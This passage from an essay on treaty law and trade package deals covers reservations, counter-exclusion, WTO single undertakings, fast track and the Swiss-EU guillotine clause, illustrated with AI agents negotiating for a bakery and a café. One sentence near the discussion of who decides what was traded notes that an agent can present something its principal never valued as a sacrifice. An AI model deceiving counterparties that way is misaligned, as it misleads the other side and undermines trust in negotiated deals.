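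American officials have since begun to act on deep-seabed mining, the one part of the Convention their government rejected. In April 2025 President Donald Trump ordered faster permits under a 1980 US law on mining in international waters. The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, applied for a permit within days. The Seabed Authority's secretary-general objected that no state may mine the deep seabed outside the Convention's rules.

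Schuler reported in June that a second firm's exploration application had passed an early check by the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the agency in charge (*NOAA Advances Deep Sea Minerals Application in Latest U.S. Seabed Mining Move*, 2026). The Metals Company expects a decision on its exploration license and commercial permit by mid-December, according to Marine Technology News (*The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month*, 2026).

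Conservation groups sued in September. The Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026) presents the case as a dispute over the American statute, in which NOAA allegedly withheld documents that the public had a right to see. The suit will therefore probably not decide whether an outsider may mine. The Convention also requires its members not to recognize rights to minerals that anyone takes outside its rules. That could make the metal harder to sell, but only if members act on it.

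### From optional codes to a single undertaking

Trade negotiators first tried partial acceptance, then abandoned it. Governments had cut tariffs in several rounds of talks under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), a 1947 treaty. In the Tokyo Round of 1973 to 1979, they turned to other barriers, such as subsidies, product standards and the rules for valuing imports at customs. According to the Senate Finance Committee's *Trade Agreements Act of 1979* (1979), 99 countries took part, and it was the first round in which governments agreed to consider changing important domestic policies.

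The results were separate codes, and each country could choose which to sign. Most developing countries signed few or none. This let willing countries go ahead, but it conflicted with GATT's most-favored-nation rule, under which a benefit given to one member must go to all, so countries that had refused a code's obligations could still claim some of its benefits. The United States resisted by requiring proof that subsidized imports had injured an American industry only when the goods came from countries that had accepted the subsidies code or similar obligations. India challenged this, and the two countries settled.

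When the next talks, the Uruguay Round, opened in 1986, ministers declared that all parts of the negotiations formed a "single undertaking". The deal covered far more than tariffs. Developing countries accepted rules on patents and copyright and a new agreement on services. In return, rich countries promised to phase out their quotas on textiles and clothing and to bring farm trade under common rules. All members got a dispute settlement system that a losing government could not block. Only four agreements, including those on government procurement and civil aircraft, stayed optional.

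The founding agreement of the WTO allows no reservations to itself, and the agreements attached to it allow only those that they specifically provide for. The consequences of refusing the package did more to keep it whole. The United States and the European Community joined the WTO and withdrew from the old GATT, so a country that refused would have lost its guaranteed access to the two largest markets. Nearly everyone joined, which shows that the single undertaking was effective but is weak evidence that each government thought the package a good deal.

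The two halves also fell due at different times, which can happen even when a package must be accepted whole. Most developing countries had to apply the main rules on patents and copyright from 2000, while importing countries could leave almost half of their textile trade under the old system until the last day of a ten-year transition, at the end of 2004.

WTO rules let a wronged member link the parts again by suspending its duties under another agreement. It may do this when a government breaks its promises on goods and retaliation in goods would be impractical or ineffective. In 2000 arbitrators allowed Ecuador to suspend some protection of European copyrights and other intellectual property because the European Union had kept unlawful rules on banana imports. Ecuador, a small economy, would have hurt itself by taxing European goods. It never used the permission, but the possibility of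 such retaliation works much like a counter-exclusion, because a state that withholds one term risks losing another that it values.

### The Doha Round

The WTO's members launched another round at Doha in 2001, again as a single undertaking. Negotiators described the approach as "nothing is agreed until everything is agreed". This rule lets a government make a tentative concession on farm subsidies, for example, without fear that others will accept it and offer nothing on industrial tariffs in return. But one unresolved issue can also delay everything already settled.

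At the WTO talks in Geneva in July 2008, Director-General Pascal Lamy had a list of 20 topics, and by his account positions had converged on 18 of them. The talks broke down on the nineteenth, a safeguard that would let developing countries raise farm tariffs when imports surged. India and the United States could not agree on how large a surge should trigger it, and none of the 18 near-agreements took effect.

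In 2011 ministers conceded that they would not finish the whole Doha round soon and agreed to look for parts they could conclude first. The first of these became the Trade Facilitation Agreement. At Nairobi in 2015 they acknowledged that some members still wanted to continue on the Doha terms and others did not. By 2026 they had still not concluded a Doha package.

The same method succeeded in the Uruguay Round in 1994 but failed in the Doha Round, probably in large part because the consequences of refusing had changed. Countries that disliked the Uruguay package stood to lose the old GATT if they refused it, while those that disliked the Doha offers could refuse and keep everything they had won in 1994. There were also more members by then, and India, Brazil and China had enough influence to reject a text agreed between the United States and the European Union.

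Separate agreements have not ended linkage at the WTO, because adding one to its rulebook still requires consensus. In 2024 India blocked an agreement on investment procedures that more than 120 members supported, even though it would have bound only those that joined. An agreement against harmful fishing subsidies entered into force in September 2025, but without broader rules that members could not agree on. To keep those rules from being forgotten, members made it end automatically after four years unless they add the rules or decide to keep the agreement.

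One part of the Uruguay bargain has stopped working because the United States has blocked appointments to the WTO's appeals court, which has been unable to hear cases since December 2019. A government that loses a dispute can now appeal and keep the ruling from taking effect while the appeal is pending, unless it has agreed to another form of appeal. Members made concessions in 1994 partly to get binding judgments, and they still owe those concessions. This happened without any state making a reservation. A ban on partial approval protects a package when states join, but a member can still disable a term later by refusing to do its part.

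### The Kennedy Round and the deal Congress refused

The US Congress had earlier split up a trade package from the Kennedy Round of 1964 to 1967. American negotiators had authority from Congress to cut tariffs, but their partners also wanted changes to two American laws that this authority did not cover.

One was a customs rule called American Selling Price. For certain chemicals, mostly dyes and pigments, customs officers applied the tariff to the price of the equivalent American product instead of the import's price. If a foreign dye cost $1.00, its American equivalent cost $1.50 and the tariff was 40%, the importer paid 60 cents instead of 40. According to *Obstacle to International Trade*, a Harvard Crimson article from just after the round, the negotiators tentatively agreed to seek the rule's repeal in return for further concessions from the Common Market, Britain and Switzerland.

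The negotiators kept this trade separate from the main one, in which they used their existing authority to cut duties on 95% of chemical imports by nearly half in return for similar cuts abroad. If Congress refused repeal, only the separate trade would fail. This was a sensible precaution, since the chemical industry was lobbying hard and the Senate had already passed a resolution against agreements that exceeded the negotiators' authority.

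The other concession was an antidumping code. Dumping means selling goods abroad for less than at home, and an American law of 1921 imposed a special duty on dumped goods that injured an American industry. Other countries, especially in Europe, thought the United States applied the law too readily. The code, which the United States and 17 other countries signed in June 1967, allowed the duty only if dumping was "demonstrably the principal cause" of material injury.

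The Johnson administration maintained that the code was consistent with the 1921 law and needed no vote. The Senate Finance Committee's staff explained why they disagreed in *The Antidumping Act of 1921 and the International Antidumping Code* (1968). The Tariff Commission, which decided whether an industry had been injured, had treated any harm above a trivial level as injury. If foreign growers dumped apples that were then made into applesauce, the old law could protect American applesauce makers, but the code could not, because it protected only producers of a "like product". At a hearing, a lawyer for the administration conceded that the commission could not always reach the same result under both.

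The staff also noticed that the United States had signed "definitively and without reservation", while Canada, Britain and the Common Market countries had arranged to put the code before their parliaments. American negotiators had in effect promised something that was for Congress to decide. In 1968 Congress responded by telling the Tariff Commission to follow the 1921 law wherever the code conflicted with it. Congress also did not repeal American Selling Price, so the Europeans withheld the concessions they had offered in exchange for repeal.

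The two refusals had different effects. The negotiators had made the chemicals exchange conditional, so both sides returned to where they had been. On dumping, the other signatories had accepted limits on their own duties but did not get the full American limits they had bargained for.

### Votes without amendments

The Trade Act of 1974 was meant to prevent a repeat. It let the president negotiate on barriers other than tariffs, but any agreement would need a law approving it and making the necessary changes to American statutes. Congress promised to vote on that law, known as the implementing bill, within fixed deadlines, after at most 20 hours of debate in the Senate, and without amending it. A simple majority in each house was enough. The procedure became known as fast track.

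Defenders of fast track argue that it makes American negotiators credible, because a foreign government will not make its best offer if Congress can accept that offer and delete what the United States gave in return. The bakery and the café faced the same problem when each could strike terms. The Tokyo Round provides some evidence for this argument. It opened in 1973, but the Senate Finance Committee says real bargaining began only after the Trade Act became law in January 1975. Fast track was not enough by itself, though, since the talks then made little progress until 1977, partly because the United States and Europe disagreed about how to handle farm trade.

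Critics object that the rule strips legislators of control. A member who supports most of a trade deal but opposes one chapter has to accept the chapter or vote against the whole deal. The administration can therefore include terms that would lose a separate vote. The implementing bill can also carry unrelated provisions. The 1994 bill for the Uruguay Round, for example, set payment terms for three companies' wireless licenses.

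In 1979, however, Congress had exercised much of its control before the vote. The Trade Act required the president to consult congressional committees and to give 90 days' notice before entering into an agreement. Senators and their staff read negotiating papers and sat in on sessions in Geneva. Committees of both houses then settled their differences over the implementing bill, and their lawyers helped to draft it. The Senate Finance Committee wrote that virtually every provision reflected the committees' decisions. The bill, which also finally abolished American Selling Price, passed the House by 395 to 7 and the Senate by 90 to 4.

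The committee was praising an arrangement that gave it a great deal of influence, while members outside the relevant committees had much less. Even the committees could change the American statute more freely than the agreements, which were nearly finished by the time the president gave notice. The criticism that legislators lost control is therefore fair for most of them, but weaker for Congress as a whole.

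Congress can also use its power to refuse. Fast track is a rule of procedure that either house may change, and in 2008 the House suspended the deadline for a trade agreement with Colombia. In 2019 House Democrats withheld a vote on a new agreement with Mexico and Canada that all three governments had already signed. The governments amended it to strengthen enforcement of labor rules and remove a guarantee of ten years' exclusive rights for certain medicines, and the House then approved it by a wide margin.

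The House had in effect made a counter-offer, which Mexico and Canada were free to refuse, but they had a strong reason to agree because they depended on the American market. A person whose AI agent brings back a contract from a large company could also make a counter-offer, but would usually have far less leverage. The consultation before the 1979 vote is the more useful part of the model for that person, because it let Congress influence the deal while the negotiators could still trade one term for another.

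## Legal tests of whether a term can be separated

A ban on reservations or a vote without amendments keeps a package whole by treating every term as essential. Most agreements have no such rule, so someone has to work out which terms a party can drop without undermining the rest. Treaty law has three tests for this. It also has one remedy, the counter-exclusion, for parties that think another state has dropped too much.

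If the bakery's contract with the café were a treaty, the tests would give different results for early delivery (a traded term), the key (a dependent term) and the website listing (a separable term).

### Weighing interdependence

Guideline 3.1.5.6 of the Commission's Guide refines the object-and-purpose test for treaties with many interdependent rights and duties. Under the final wording, which the Centre for International Law reproduces, anyone assessing a reservation to such a treaty must consider how far its provisions depend on one another, how important the reserved provision is to the treaty's general tenor, and how much the reservation would affect the treaty.

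The Commission first drafted this guideline for human rights treaties and widened it in 2011. Human rights are interdependent because they support one another, as free speech supports the right to vote. Terms that negotiators traded for one another are linked by the bargain instead, so the guideline fits them less well.

The website listing is easy to separate, because it is unimportant and no other term depends on it. The promise of a key is small, but the bakery cannot deliver early without the key, so a judge who considers interdependence would see that striking the promise does real damage. Early delivery is the hardest term to classify. The contract exists to supply the café with bread, and it still does that if the bread arrives at nine. A judge could therefore find that the contract keeps its essential purpose, even though the café has lost the only thing it got for giving up sixty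 days of credit.

The guideline does not rank the three considerations. The final test is still whether the treaty keeps its reason for existing, and a treaty can pass that test even if one party loses everything it bargained for.

### Treaties that apply whole or not at all

A reserving state can normally join a treaty once one other state accepts its reservation. But article 20(2) of the Vienna Convention requires every party to accept the reservation when the limited number of negotiating states and the treaty's object and purpose show that applying the whole treaty among all the parties was an essential condition of each one's consent. Under guideline 4.3.4, a single objection then keeps the reserving state out of the treaty, even in relation to states that accepted the reservation.

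Four states that agree to build and run a dam on a shared river might have such a treaty. If the upstream state could refuse the schedule for releasing water, the others would have paid for a dam of little use to them.

If article 20(2) applied to the café's contract, neither side could strike any term without the other's consent. This would fully protect the trade without anyone having to find out which terms the agents exchanged. But it would protect the website listing as much as early delivery, so the bakery would need permission for a change that would barely affect the café.

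The number of negotiators is also a poor sign of whether they traded terms. The Law of the Sea Convention was a package deal, for example, but more than 150 states negotiated it, so Article 20(2) could hardly have protected the package.

### When a party challenges or leaves a treaty

Article 44 of the Vienna Convention applies later, when a state already bound by a treaty wants to escape from it. A state that withdraws must normally give up the whole treaty. A state that challenges a treaty on a recognized legal ground, such as a mistake about the facts, must normally challenge all of it too. If the ground concerns only particular clauses, however, those clauses alone fall away, provided that they meet three conditions:

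- The parties can apply the rest of the treaty without them.
- Accepting them was not an essential basis of the other side's consent to the treaty as a whole.
- It would not be unjust to keep performing the rest.

Suppose a party to the café's contract has a valid ground for escaping one of the three terms. The website listing meets all the conditions, so it can be removed on its own. The key fails the first condition, because early delivery doesn't work without it. Early delivery meets the first, because the café can still pay promptly for bread that comes at nine. It probably fails the second, because the café wanted it enough to give up its credit, and it clearly fails the third, because the café would go on paying promptly and get nothing in return. The bakery would therefore have to challenge the whole contract or keep delivering early.

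Article 44 is the only one of these tests that sorts all three terms correctly. Its first condition covers dependent terms, and its second covers important trades. Its third covers smaller trades, where a party would have signed without the term but still gave something up to get it.

If a state signed a treaty because another state threatened its envoy, or illegally threatened the state itself with force, the whole treaty is void and none of its clauses can be separated. A state that was the victim of fraud or bribery can challenge either the whole treaty or, if the three conditions allow, only the affected clauses.

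A state cannot use Article 44 to drop a term simply because it dislikes the term, since dislike is not a legal ground for doing so. People approving a new agreement could apply the article's conditions only by analogy.

### The dispute over article 66

Counter-exclusion came out of a dispute about the Vienna Convention. Article 53 makes a treaty void if it conflicts with a peremptory norm, a rule so basic that states cannot agree to set it aside, such as the ban on genocide. Under article 64, a new peremptory norm also ends any older treaty that conflicts with it. The governments that negotiated the Convention in 1968 and 1969 had no agreed list of these norms, and many feared that a state could escape an inconvenient treaty by claiming the treaty conflicted with one.

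Article 66 lets either side take a dispute about article 53 or 64 to the International Court of Justice. Other disputes under Part V, which contains the rules on invalidating and ending treaties, can go to non-binding conciliation. According to the International Law Commission, many states considered these procedures essential to prevent abuse of Part V.

Syria joined the Convention in 1970 but refused conciliation. Tunisia joined in 1971 and refused to go to the Court unless all sides consented. The Soviet Union rejected both procedures in 1986, as did several of its allies. Tunisia could claim that a treaty was void under article 53, and the other side could not take the claim to the Court without Tunisia's consent.

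An ordinary objection would have changed nothing, and a maximum objection would have prevented the whole Convention, including its uncontroversial rules on how states make and interpret treaties, from applying between the objecting and reserving states. Several objecting states therefore kept the Convention in force but excluded the rules to which the refused procedure applied.

| Objecting state | What remained with Tunisia, which refused the Court | What remained with Syria, which refused conciliation |
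|---|---|---|
| Sweden, Japan, the Netherlands | The Convention without articles 53 and 64 | The Convention without the rules subject to conciliation |
| United States, if it ever joins | The Convention without articles 53 and 64 | The Convention without the rules subject to conciliation |
| New Zealand | The Convention without articles 53 and 64 | Nothing |
| Britain, at first | Nothing | Nothing |

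The United States signed in 1970 but has never ratified, so it could only announce what it would do as a party. Tanzania applied the same idea in reverse by declaring that a state making a reservation to any part of Part V could not use article 66 against it.

Britain changed its approach in June 1987, when the Foreign and Commonwealth Office answered the Soviet reservation by excluding all of Part V. It argued that the procedures were "inextricably linked" with the rules they served, and that the conference had accepted the new rules in Part V only because it got the procedures in return. The second argument, that the terms were traded, is more convincing than the first, that the rules depend on the procedures, because states apply most of international law without a compulsory court and could have applied article 53 that way. Germany also called the articles inextricably linked, yet it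 made only an ordinary objection.

Even without article 53, Tunisia was not free to make treaties in support of genocide because, as the Netherlands and the United States pointed out, states keep any duties they have under international law outside the Convention. The Commission calls the effect of a counter-exclusion "deregulatory", meaning that the two states fall back on whatever law applied between them before the treaty.

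This may explain why the counter-exclusions did not persuade many states to accept article 66. Bulgaria, Hungary, the Czech Republic and Mongolia withdrew their reservations in the early 1990s, but communist rule had just ended there, so the objections were probably not the main cause. Vietnam, Saudi Arabia, Armenia and Brazil joined with reservations to article 66 after 2000. These governments apparently did not mind that the linked rules would not apply between them and a few partners.

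The threat should work better where each side values what it would lose. If the café strikes prompt payment and the bakery responds by cancelling early delivery, the café gets 0 instead of the 100 it hoped for. It would get 50 by leaving the contract alone, so it no longer has a reason to strike the term.

### How close the link must be

A party could also abuse this power. Suppose the bakery strikes the website listing and the café responds by cancelling prompt payment. The café would get early delivery without giving anything in return, and the bakery would lose 50. The Commission considered it unacceptable for a state to use another party's reservation as an excuse to exclude any provisions it dislikes.

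Under Guideline 3.4.2, a state that objects to a reservation may exclude additional provisions only if they have a "sufficient link" with the provisions the other state reserved and excluding them would not defeat the treaty's object and purpose between the two states. If it did, applying the remaining provisions would make little sense.

The Commission considered requiring an "intrinsic", "indissociable" or "inextricable" link before it chose "sufficient". It preferred the vaguer word so that states could take account of the circumstances and later practice could clarify the standard. It also acknowledged that it was probably developing the law more than recording it. This was a fair assessment, because nearly all the practice it could find concerned article 66.

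The guideline does not specify whether a trade alone creates a sufficient link. The Commission described the objectors as protecting a package deal, which suggests it does. But it also concluded from their practice that the provisions must have an intrinsic link, which suggests they must concern the same subject. In the article 66 dispute, the terms were part of a package deal and also concerned the same subject. Passage through straits and a share in seabed mining would be linked only by the trade. If the provisions must share a subject, counter-exclusion cannot protect trades across unrelated issues, which account for much of what negotiators gain by bundling.

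### The charge that it is a disguised reservation

Tunisia had refused only the Court's compulsory role. Sweden responded by removing articles 53 and 64 as well, a change Tunisia had not proposed. The legal scholar Jerzy Sztucki argued in 1977 that such a response is an objection combined with a new reservation aimed at a single state. Giorgio Gaja, who later joined the Commission, argued in 1987 that the change needs the reserving state's agreement, and that without it the two states have no treaty with each other.

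Belgium's conduct supports this view. It joined the Convention in 1992 and then made a late reservation. Under that reservation, articles 53 and 64 do not bind Belgium in its relations with any party that rejects the Court's role under article 66. This had the same effect as Sweden's earlier objection.

Others replied that treating counter-exclusions as reservations would make them nearly useless. A state has usually already joined the treaty when another state makes a reservation, so it can no longer make its own. They also found it contradictory to restrict counter-exclusions when a state may refuse, for any reason, to let the treaty apply at all between itself and the reserving state.

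The point about timing is strong, but the comparison with a full refusal is not. Refusing the whole treaty puts both sides back where they were without it, while a state that chooses which terms to remove can leave the other side with mostly burdens.

The Commission compromised by saying that counter-exclusions resemble "counter-reservations" in some ways but are not reservations, while still requiring them to meet the conditions for reservations. Guideline 4.3.7 gives the reserving state twelve months from notice of the counter-exclusion to refuse treaty relations with the objector. If the reserving state stays silent, the treaty applies between the two states without the terms that either of them excluded. In 2011, Pellet and Daniel Müller wrote that an earlier version of the rule seemed to make the counter-exclusion depend on the reserving state's consent, which is close to what Gaja had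 proposed.

The procedure resembles a short negotiation. One state makes a reservation, the other objects, and the reserving state then decides whether to keep the remaining terms. The objector also has twelve months to react to the original reservation, so the two states may not know their final terms for almost two years. That delay is tolerable in a convention that will last for decades, but a café ordering bread for tomorrow needs an answer within hours.

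### The guillotine clause

Parties can avoid arguments about whether terms are linked by stating the links in the agreement. Switzerland is not a member of the European Union (EU), and in 1992 its voters rejected joining the looser European Economic Area. In 1999 Switzerland and the EU signed seven agreements covering the free movement of people, air transport, land transport, farm goods, product approvals, public procurement and research. Under the "guillotine clause", if either side ends one of the agreements, all seven stop applying six months later.

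The EU wanted this clause so that Switzerland could not keep its access to the European market while dropping free movement. Under the clause, nobody has to prove which concessions were traded for which. But it ties all the agreements together equally tightly, so a dispute over farm goods could end an agreement on flights.

In February 2014, 50.3% of Swiss voters approved an initiative for immigration quotas, which the agreement on free movement does not allow. To avoid losing the other agreements, Parliament passed a law without quotas in 2016. It only required employers in occupations with high unemployment to report vacancies, so that local job seekers could apply first. In 2020, 61.7% of voters rejected an initiative to end free movement. In June 2026, voters also rejected a proposal to cap the population at ten million, as Romy and Pisani report in *Swiss vote eases pressure, but EU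 agreements remain uncertain* (2026). The cap could eventually have forced the government to end free movement.

The guillotine clause probably helped hold the package together, but the narrow majority that voted for quotas in 2014 did not get them. The 2020 vote gave the package a firmer basis because voters decided directly whether to end free movement and risk losing the other agreements.

### The new Swiss-EU package

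The EU later demanded a common system for updating the agreements, settling disputes and controlling state aid. Switzerland ended talks on an earlier version in 2021. Negotiators largely finished a new package, often called Bilaterals III, in December 2024.

The package includes a more precise remedy than the guillotine clause. If arbitrators find that Switzerland has broken one of the single-market agreements and Switzerland does not comply with the ruling, the EU may take compensatory measures under that agreement or another one. This resembles counter-exclusion, except that arbitrators can then decide whether the measures are proportionate.

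The Swiss government divided the package for approval at home. One part stabilizes existing relations with the EU, mainly by updating the older agreements. New agreements on electricity, food safety and health are separate. Voters could accept the stabilization part while refusing the electricity agreement, but they could not accept electricity while refusing stabilization, because the new agreements can take effect only if the stabilization part does.

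The Council of States, the upper house, backed the package in principle by 29 votes to 15, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss Senate gives clear backing to EU treaty package* (2026). It then sent the main part to the lower house, with the health and food safety agreements next (Swissinfo, *Swiss Senate approves Erasmus+ funding and sends EU treaty to House*, October 1). It planned to begin on electricity in December.

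Le News' *Switzerland’s upper house puts its stamp on the EU deal* (2026) reports that senators debated the main part of the package for about 24 hours. They approved 3.3 billion francs for Switzerland's future contributions to European cohesion, mostly to reduce economic and social disparities. Switzerland would pay the money between 2030 and 2036, and only if the package takes effect.

The senators could not rewrite the agreements, but they could change the Swiss laws that would carry them out. They voted to bar EU citizens who are unemployed or receive social assistance from applying for a new permanent-residence status. The government argued that a blanket exclusion of welfare recipients would violate the agreement on free movement. If the government is right, such a law would reduce what Switzerland gives under the agreement without a formal reservation.

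Parliament has also disagreed about which kind of referendum to hold. An optional referendum, held if 50,000 voters or eight cantons request it within 100 days, needs only a simple majority of voters. The Council of States wants a mandatory referendum, in which a majority of the cantons must also agree. Le News' *Swiss parliament split over how to put EU deals to a vote* (2026) reports that in November one committee of the National Council, the lower house, voted 14 to 11 for a mandatory referendum, while another voted 15 to 10 for an optional one. The second committee also approved the stabilization part by 15 to 9. The National Council reserved six days for the debate in a session that ends on December 18.

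Swiss voters may therefore get a more limited form of partial approval than states get through reservations. They can choose among the parts the government separated, but they cannot strike a clause within one of them.

### Who decides what was traded

Under the rules on reservations, each state mostly decides for itself whether a term can be separated. The International Law Commission holds that a state may object to a reservation for any reason, even a purely political one, without explaining why. Otherwise, it argues, states would have a right to impose reservations on one another. A counter-exclusion, in which the objecting state excludes further provisions in response, requires a sufficient link between those provisions and the ones reserved. But the Vienna Convention gives no court general power to check for that link, because Article 66, on judicial settlement, covers only disputes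 under Part V, and the rules on reservations are in Part II. In practice, the objecting state asserts the link, and the reserving state can accept the reduced treaty or have no treaty with that state.

The parties cannot reliably judge whether a term is separable, because one that wants to drop the term has a reason to call it separable, while one that wants to keep it has a reason to say it was given in exchange for something else. Article 44 allows evidence from outside the treaty about what was essential to a party's consent, but negotiators do not always record their trades, and a record may not be conclusive. In the dispute over transit passage, lawyers could not agree on whether ships had gained anything new, and nobody can judge what a concession was worth without knowing what each side had before.

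AI negotiating agents could leave a much fuller record. A transcript might show that the café's agent offered prompt payment and asked for early delivery in the same message. But it would not show whether the café would have paid promptly anyway, since an agent can present something its principal never cared about as a sacrifice. The only party likely to know is a mediator that has seen both sides' private valuations. If the mediator decided which terms were linked, it would also be deciding what each principal could refuse.

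## Treaties designed to be accepted in parts

Negotiators can write into the agreement which terms a party may leave out. This can prevent many arguments over which terms were traded, and everyone knows the possible combinations while they can still ask for something in return.

### Options in the text

Article 17 of the Vienna Convention lets a state consent to part of a treaty if the treaty permits it. Under the same article, a state that joins a treaty offering a choice between differing provisions must make clear which one it accepts.

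The International Law Commission counts only some of these choices as reservations. Under guideline 1.5.3 of its Guide, a state makes no reservation when it accepts an optional extra duty or chooses between provisions that the treaty offers as alternatives. For example, the Law of the Sea Convention bans most reservations, but its article 287 lets each state choose whether its disputes go to the International Court of Justice, a special tribunal in Hamburg or one of two kinds of arbitration. If a treaty imposes a duty on every state but allows states to exclude it, a state that excludes the duty when it joins makes a reservation, which the treaty authorizes.

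These clauses differ in what happens to a party that says nothing.

| Clause | Position of a party that says nothing | Does a party that uses the clause make a reservation? |
|---|---|---|
| A duty that parties may exclude | It has the duty | Yes, an authorized one |
| An optional extra duty | It does not have the duty | No |
| A choice between provisions | It gets the treaty's default, if there is one | No |

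The default can matter a great deal. Under the Law of the Sea Convention, disputes go to arbitration by default if the states involved have not chosen a procedure. Neither China nor the Philippines had chosen one, so the Philippines could take the South China Sea dispute to arbitration even though China refused to take part.

A state may also attach a condition when it accepts an optional duty, and under the same guideline that condition is not a reservation either. Turkey attached such a condition when it tried to limit the European Court's jurisdiction to events on Turkish territory.

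### The European Social Charter

The European Social Charter is a treaty on labor and welfare rights among members of the Council of Europe, an organization of 46 states that is separate from the European Union. A government that joins the treaty can choose which provisions to accept, but it must accept a minimum number of them.

The 1996 version has 31 articles, each on a different right. Every party accepts all of them as aims of its policy, then chooses which ones will bind it in law. It must take at least six of nine core articles, and enough of the rest to reach either 16 articles or 63 numbered paragraphs. The core articles cover:

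- the right to work
- the right to organize
- collective bargaining
- the protection of children and young people
- social security
- social and medical assistance
- the protection of the family
- migrant workers
- equal treatment of women and men at work

There are 130 ways to choose six or more articles out of nine, so parties can have quite different duties. But two parties that each accept six must share at least three, because six plus six is three more than nine. The first version of the Charter, from 1961, required five core articles out of seven, which also guarantees an overlap of at least three.

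More than 40 states have joined one version or the other. France accepted all 98 paragraphs of the 1996 text, while Armenia accepted 67 when it ratified in 2004, four above the minimum. A party can accept more provisions later, and every five years a committee of experts goes through the remaining ones with its government and asks what prevents it from accepting them.

The weakness is that a government can choose duties its laws already meet. If it does, joining changes little at home, except that those laws become harder to repeal. The minimum limits this somewhat, because few governments already comply with enough duties to meet it.

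The article on migrant workers shows why letting governments choose which articles to accept would be risky in a bargain. It protects workers from other member countries. A government that leaves it out owes those workers nothing under the article, but its own citizens are still protected in every country that accepted it. States tolerate this in a charter of social rights. If they had been trading protection for each other's workers, each would have had a reason to leave the article out.

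### Choosing when instead of whether

The WTO's Trade Facilitation Agreement, in force since 2017, deals with delays and paperwork at borders. For example, it requires governments to publish their customs rules and give traders binding rulings in advance. Each developing country sets its own timetable, whereas the WTO required members to accept the Uruguay Round as a single undertaking, with the same deadlines for whole groups of countries.

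Rich countries had to apply everything at once. Each developing country sorted the provisions into three categories:

- **Category A:** provisions it would apply as soon as the agreement took effect, or within a year if it was one of the least developed countries.
- **Category B:** provisions it would apply later, by a date it named.
- **Category C:** provisions it would apply later and only with outside help.

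A member that expects to miss a deadline can notify the others and take up to 18 more months, or up to three years if it is among the least developed, without anyone's permission. No member can make a reservation unless all the others consent, so every provision is supposed to apply to everyone eventually.

Category C ties one promise to another in the text itself. A country does not have to carry out a provision until it has the capacity to do so. In the bakery's contract, a similar clause might start early delivery only once the café has begun paying promptly. Category C protects only one side, however. A poor country can wait for help but cannot insist on it, because donor countries promised to help on terms to be agreed, without committing to any amount.

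The design works partly because faster customs clearance mostly benefits the country that introduces it. A government that picks a late date makes its own importers wait longer for faster clearance, so it has less reason to abuse the choice than a café has to put off paying.

Members still linked the agreement to other matters, despite its flexible dates. In July 2014 India blocked the protocol that would add the agreement to the WTO's rulebook, because it wanted firmer assurances about its public food stocks. India dropped its objection that November, after the members settled the food stocks issue.

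### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The Council of Europe's (2024) convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law contains both options and an authorized reservation. The main option concerns private companies. Each party must apply the convention to its public authorities and to anyone acting for them. It must also address the risks from other private uses of AI, but it can choose to do so either by applying the convention's principles and obligations to companies or by taking "other appropriate measures".

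This was a compromise. The United States had pressed for a convention that covered the public sector, and companies only where a state opted in, while the EU wanted to cover companies too.

Each party must declare its choice when it signs or ratifies. The declarations so far differ, according to the Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*. Norway will apply the full set of principles and obligations to companies. The EU will do the same through its AI Act, which it had already passed. Ukraine will take other appropriate measures, which it does not describe in its declaration.

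The option is looser than a reservation because a party may change its declaration at any time, while a state normally cannot make a reservation after joining. A government could ratify on Norway's terms and later switch to Ukraine's. Its measures would still face two broad limits. They would have to conform to the convention's object and purpose, and they could not cut back the state's existing human rights duties.

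The Council of Europe's convention on AI permits only one reservation, which lets a federal state adjust its obligations to the division of powers between its central government and its constituent states, provided the central government applies the convention. Digital Policy Alert's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* reproduces a draft from December 2023 in which the negotiators noted that reservations "should in principle not be necessary".

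They probably needed so few reservations because the text already leaves out what many governments would have refused. The convention does not cover national defense, and a party does not have to apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests. The International Law Commission lists clauses that limit a treaty's scope among the alternatives to reservations. Such a clause excuses every party, including those that would have accepted the duty, so a treaty with very few reservations can require less than one with many.

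Despite this flexibility, the convention is not yet in force. The Treaty Database lists 21 signatories, most recently Albania in June 2026, but only one ratification, by the EU, which the Council of Europe (2026) announced on May 15. The convention needs five ratifications, including at least three from Council of Europe member states. The EU is not a member state, so at least three of the remaining four must come from member states. Treaties often take years to enter into force, and parliaments may still approve this one, but generous options do not guarantee that states will join quickly.

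### The EU code of practice and xAI

The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose AI models to document their models and have a policy for complying with copyright law. Developers of the most advanced models must also manage systemic risks. Independent experts wrote a voluntary code of practice that describes how to meet these duties. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), separate authors wrote the code's three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security.

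Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and others signed the whole code. Elon Musk's xAI said it would sign only the chapter on safety and security (Reuters, *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*, July 31, 2025). xAI complained that other parts would hold back innovation and that the copyright provisions went too far. The Commission accepted the partial signature.

xAI still has all its legal duties on transparency and copyright, even though it refused those two chapters. A company that signs a chapter can show that it complies with the AI Act by following that chapter. For transparency and copyright, xAI has to show compliance by other adequate means, which the Commission says takes more administrative work and gives less legal certainty. Meta signed none of the chapters, so it has to do this for all its duties.

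Partial approval does little harm here because the AI Act still applies. A company that refuses a chapter gives up a convenient way to prove compliance, and no other signatory made a concession in exchange for its signature. The chapters also address different duties, so a company can follow one without the others. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, developers can voluntarily sign the safety chapter even if they have no model in the most advanced class and no plans to build one.

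The refusal has probably mattered more since August 2, 2026. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gives that as the date from which the Commission could demand information, ask for access to models or order recalls. Until then, in the first year of the rules, a company with no agreed way to prove compliance had little to fear.

### Who makes reservations, and to which terms

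Researchers have mostly studied partial acceptance in human rights treaties, where governments make many reservations and the UN publishes them. Some argue that reservations let governments that intend to comply join despite differences in their laws. Critics reply that reservations let governments claim credit for promises while exempting themselves from the substance of those promises.

Neumayer (2007), in *Qualified Ratification*, tested the two views' differing predictions about democracies on six core human rights treaties. Liberal democracies make more reservations than other countries do. If reservations were mainly a device for governments that do not take human rights seriously, liberal democracies would make fewer. Neumayer concluded that the data strongly favor the first view.

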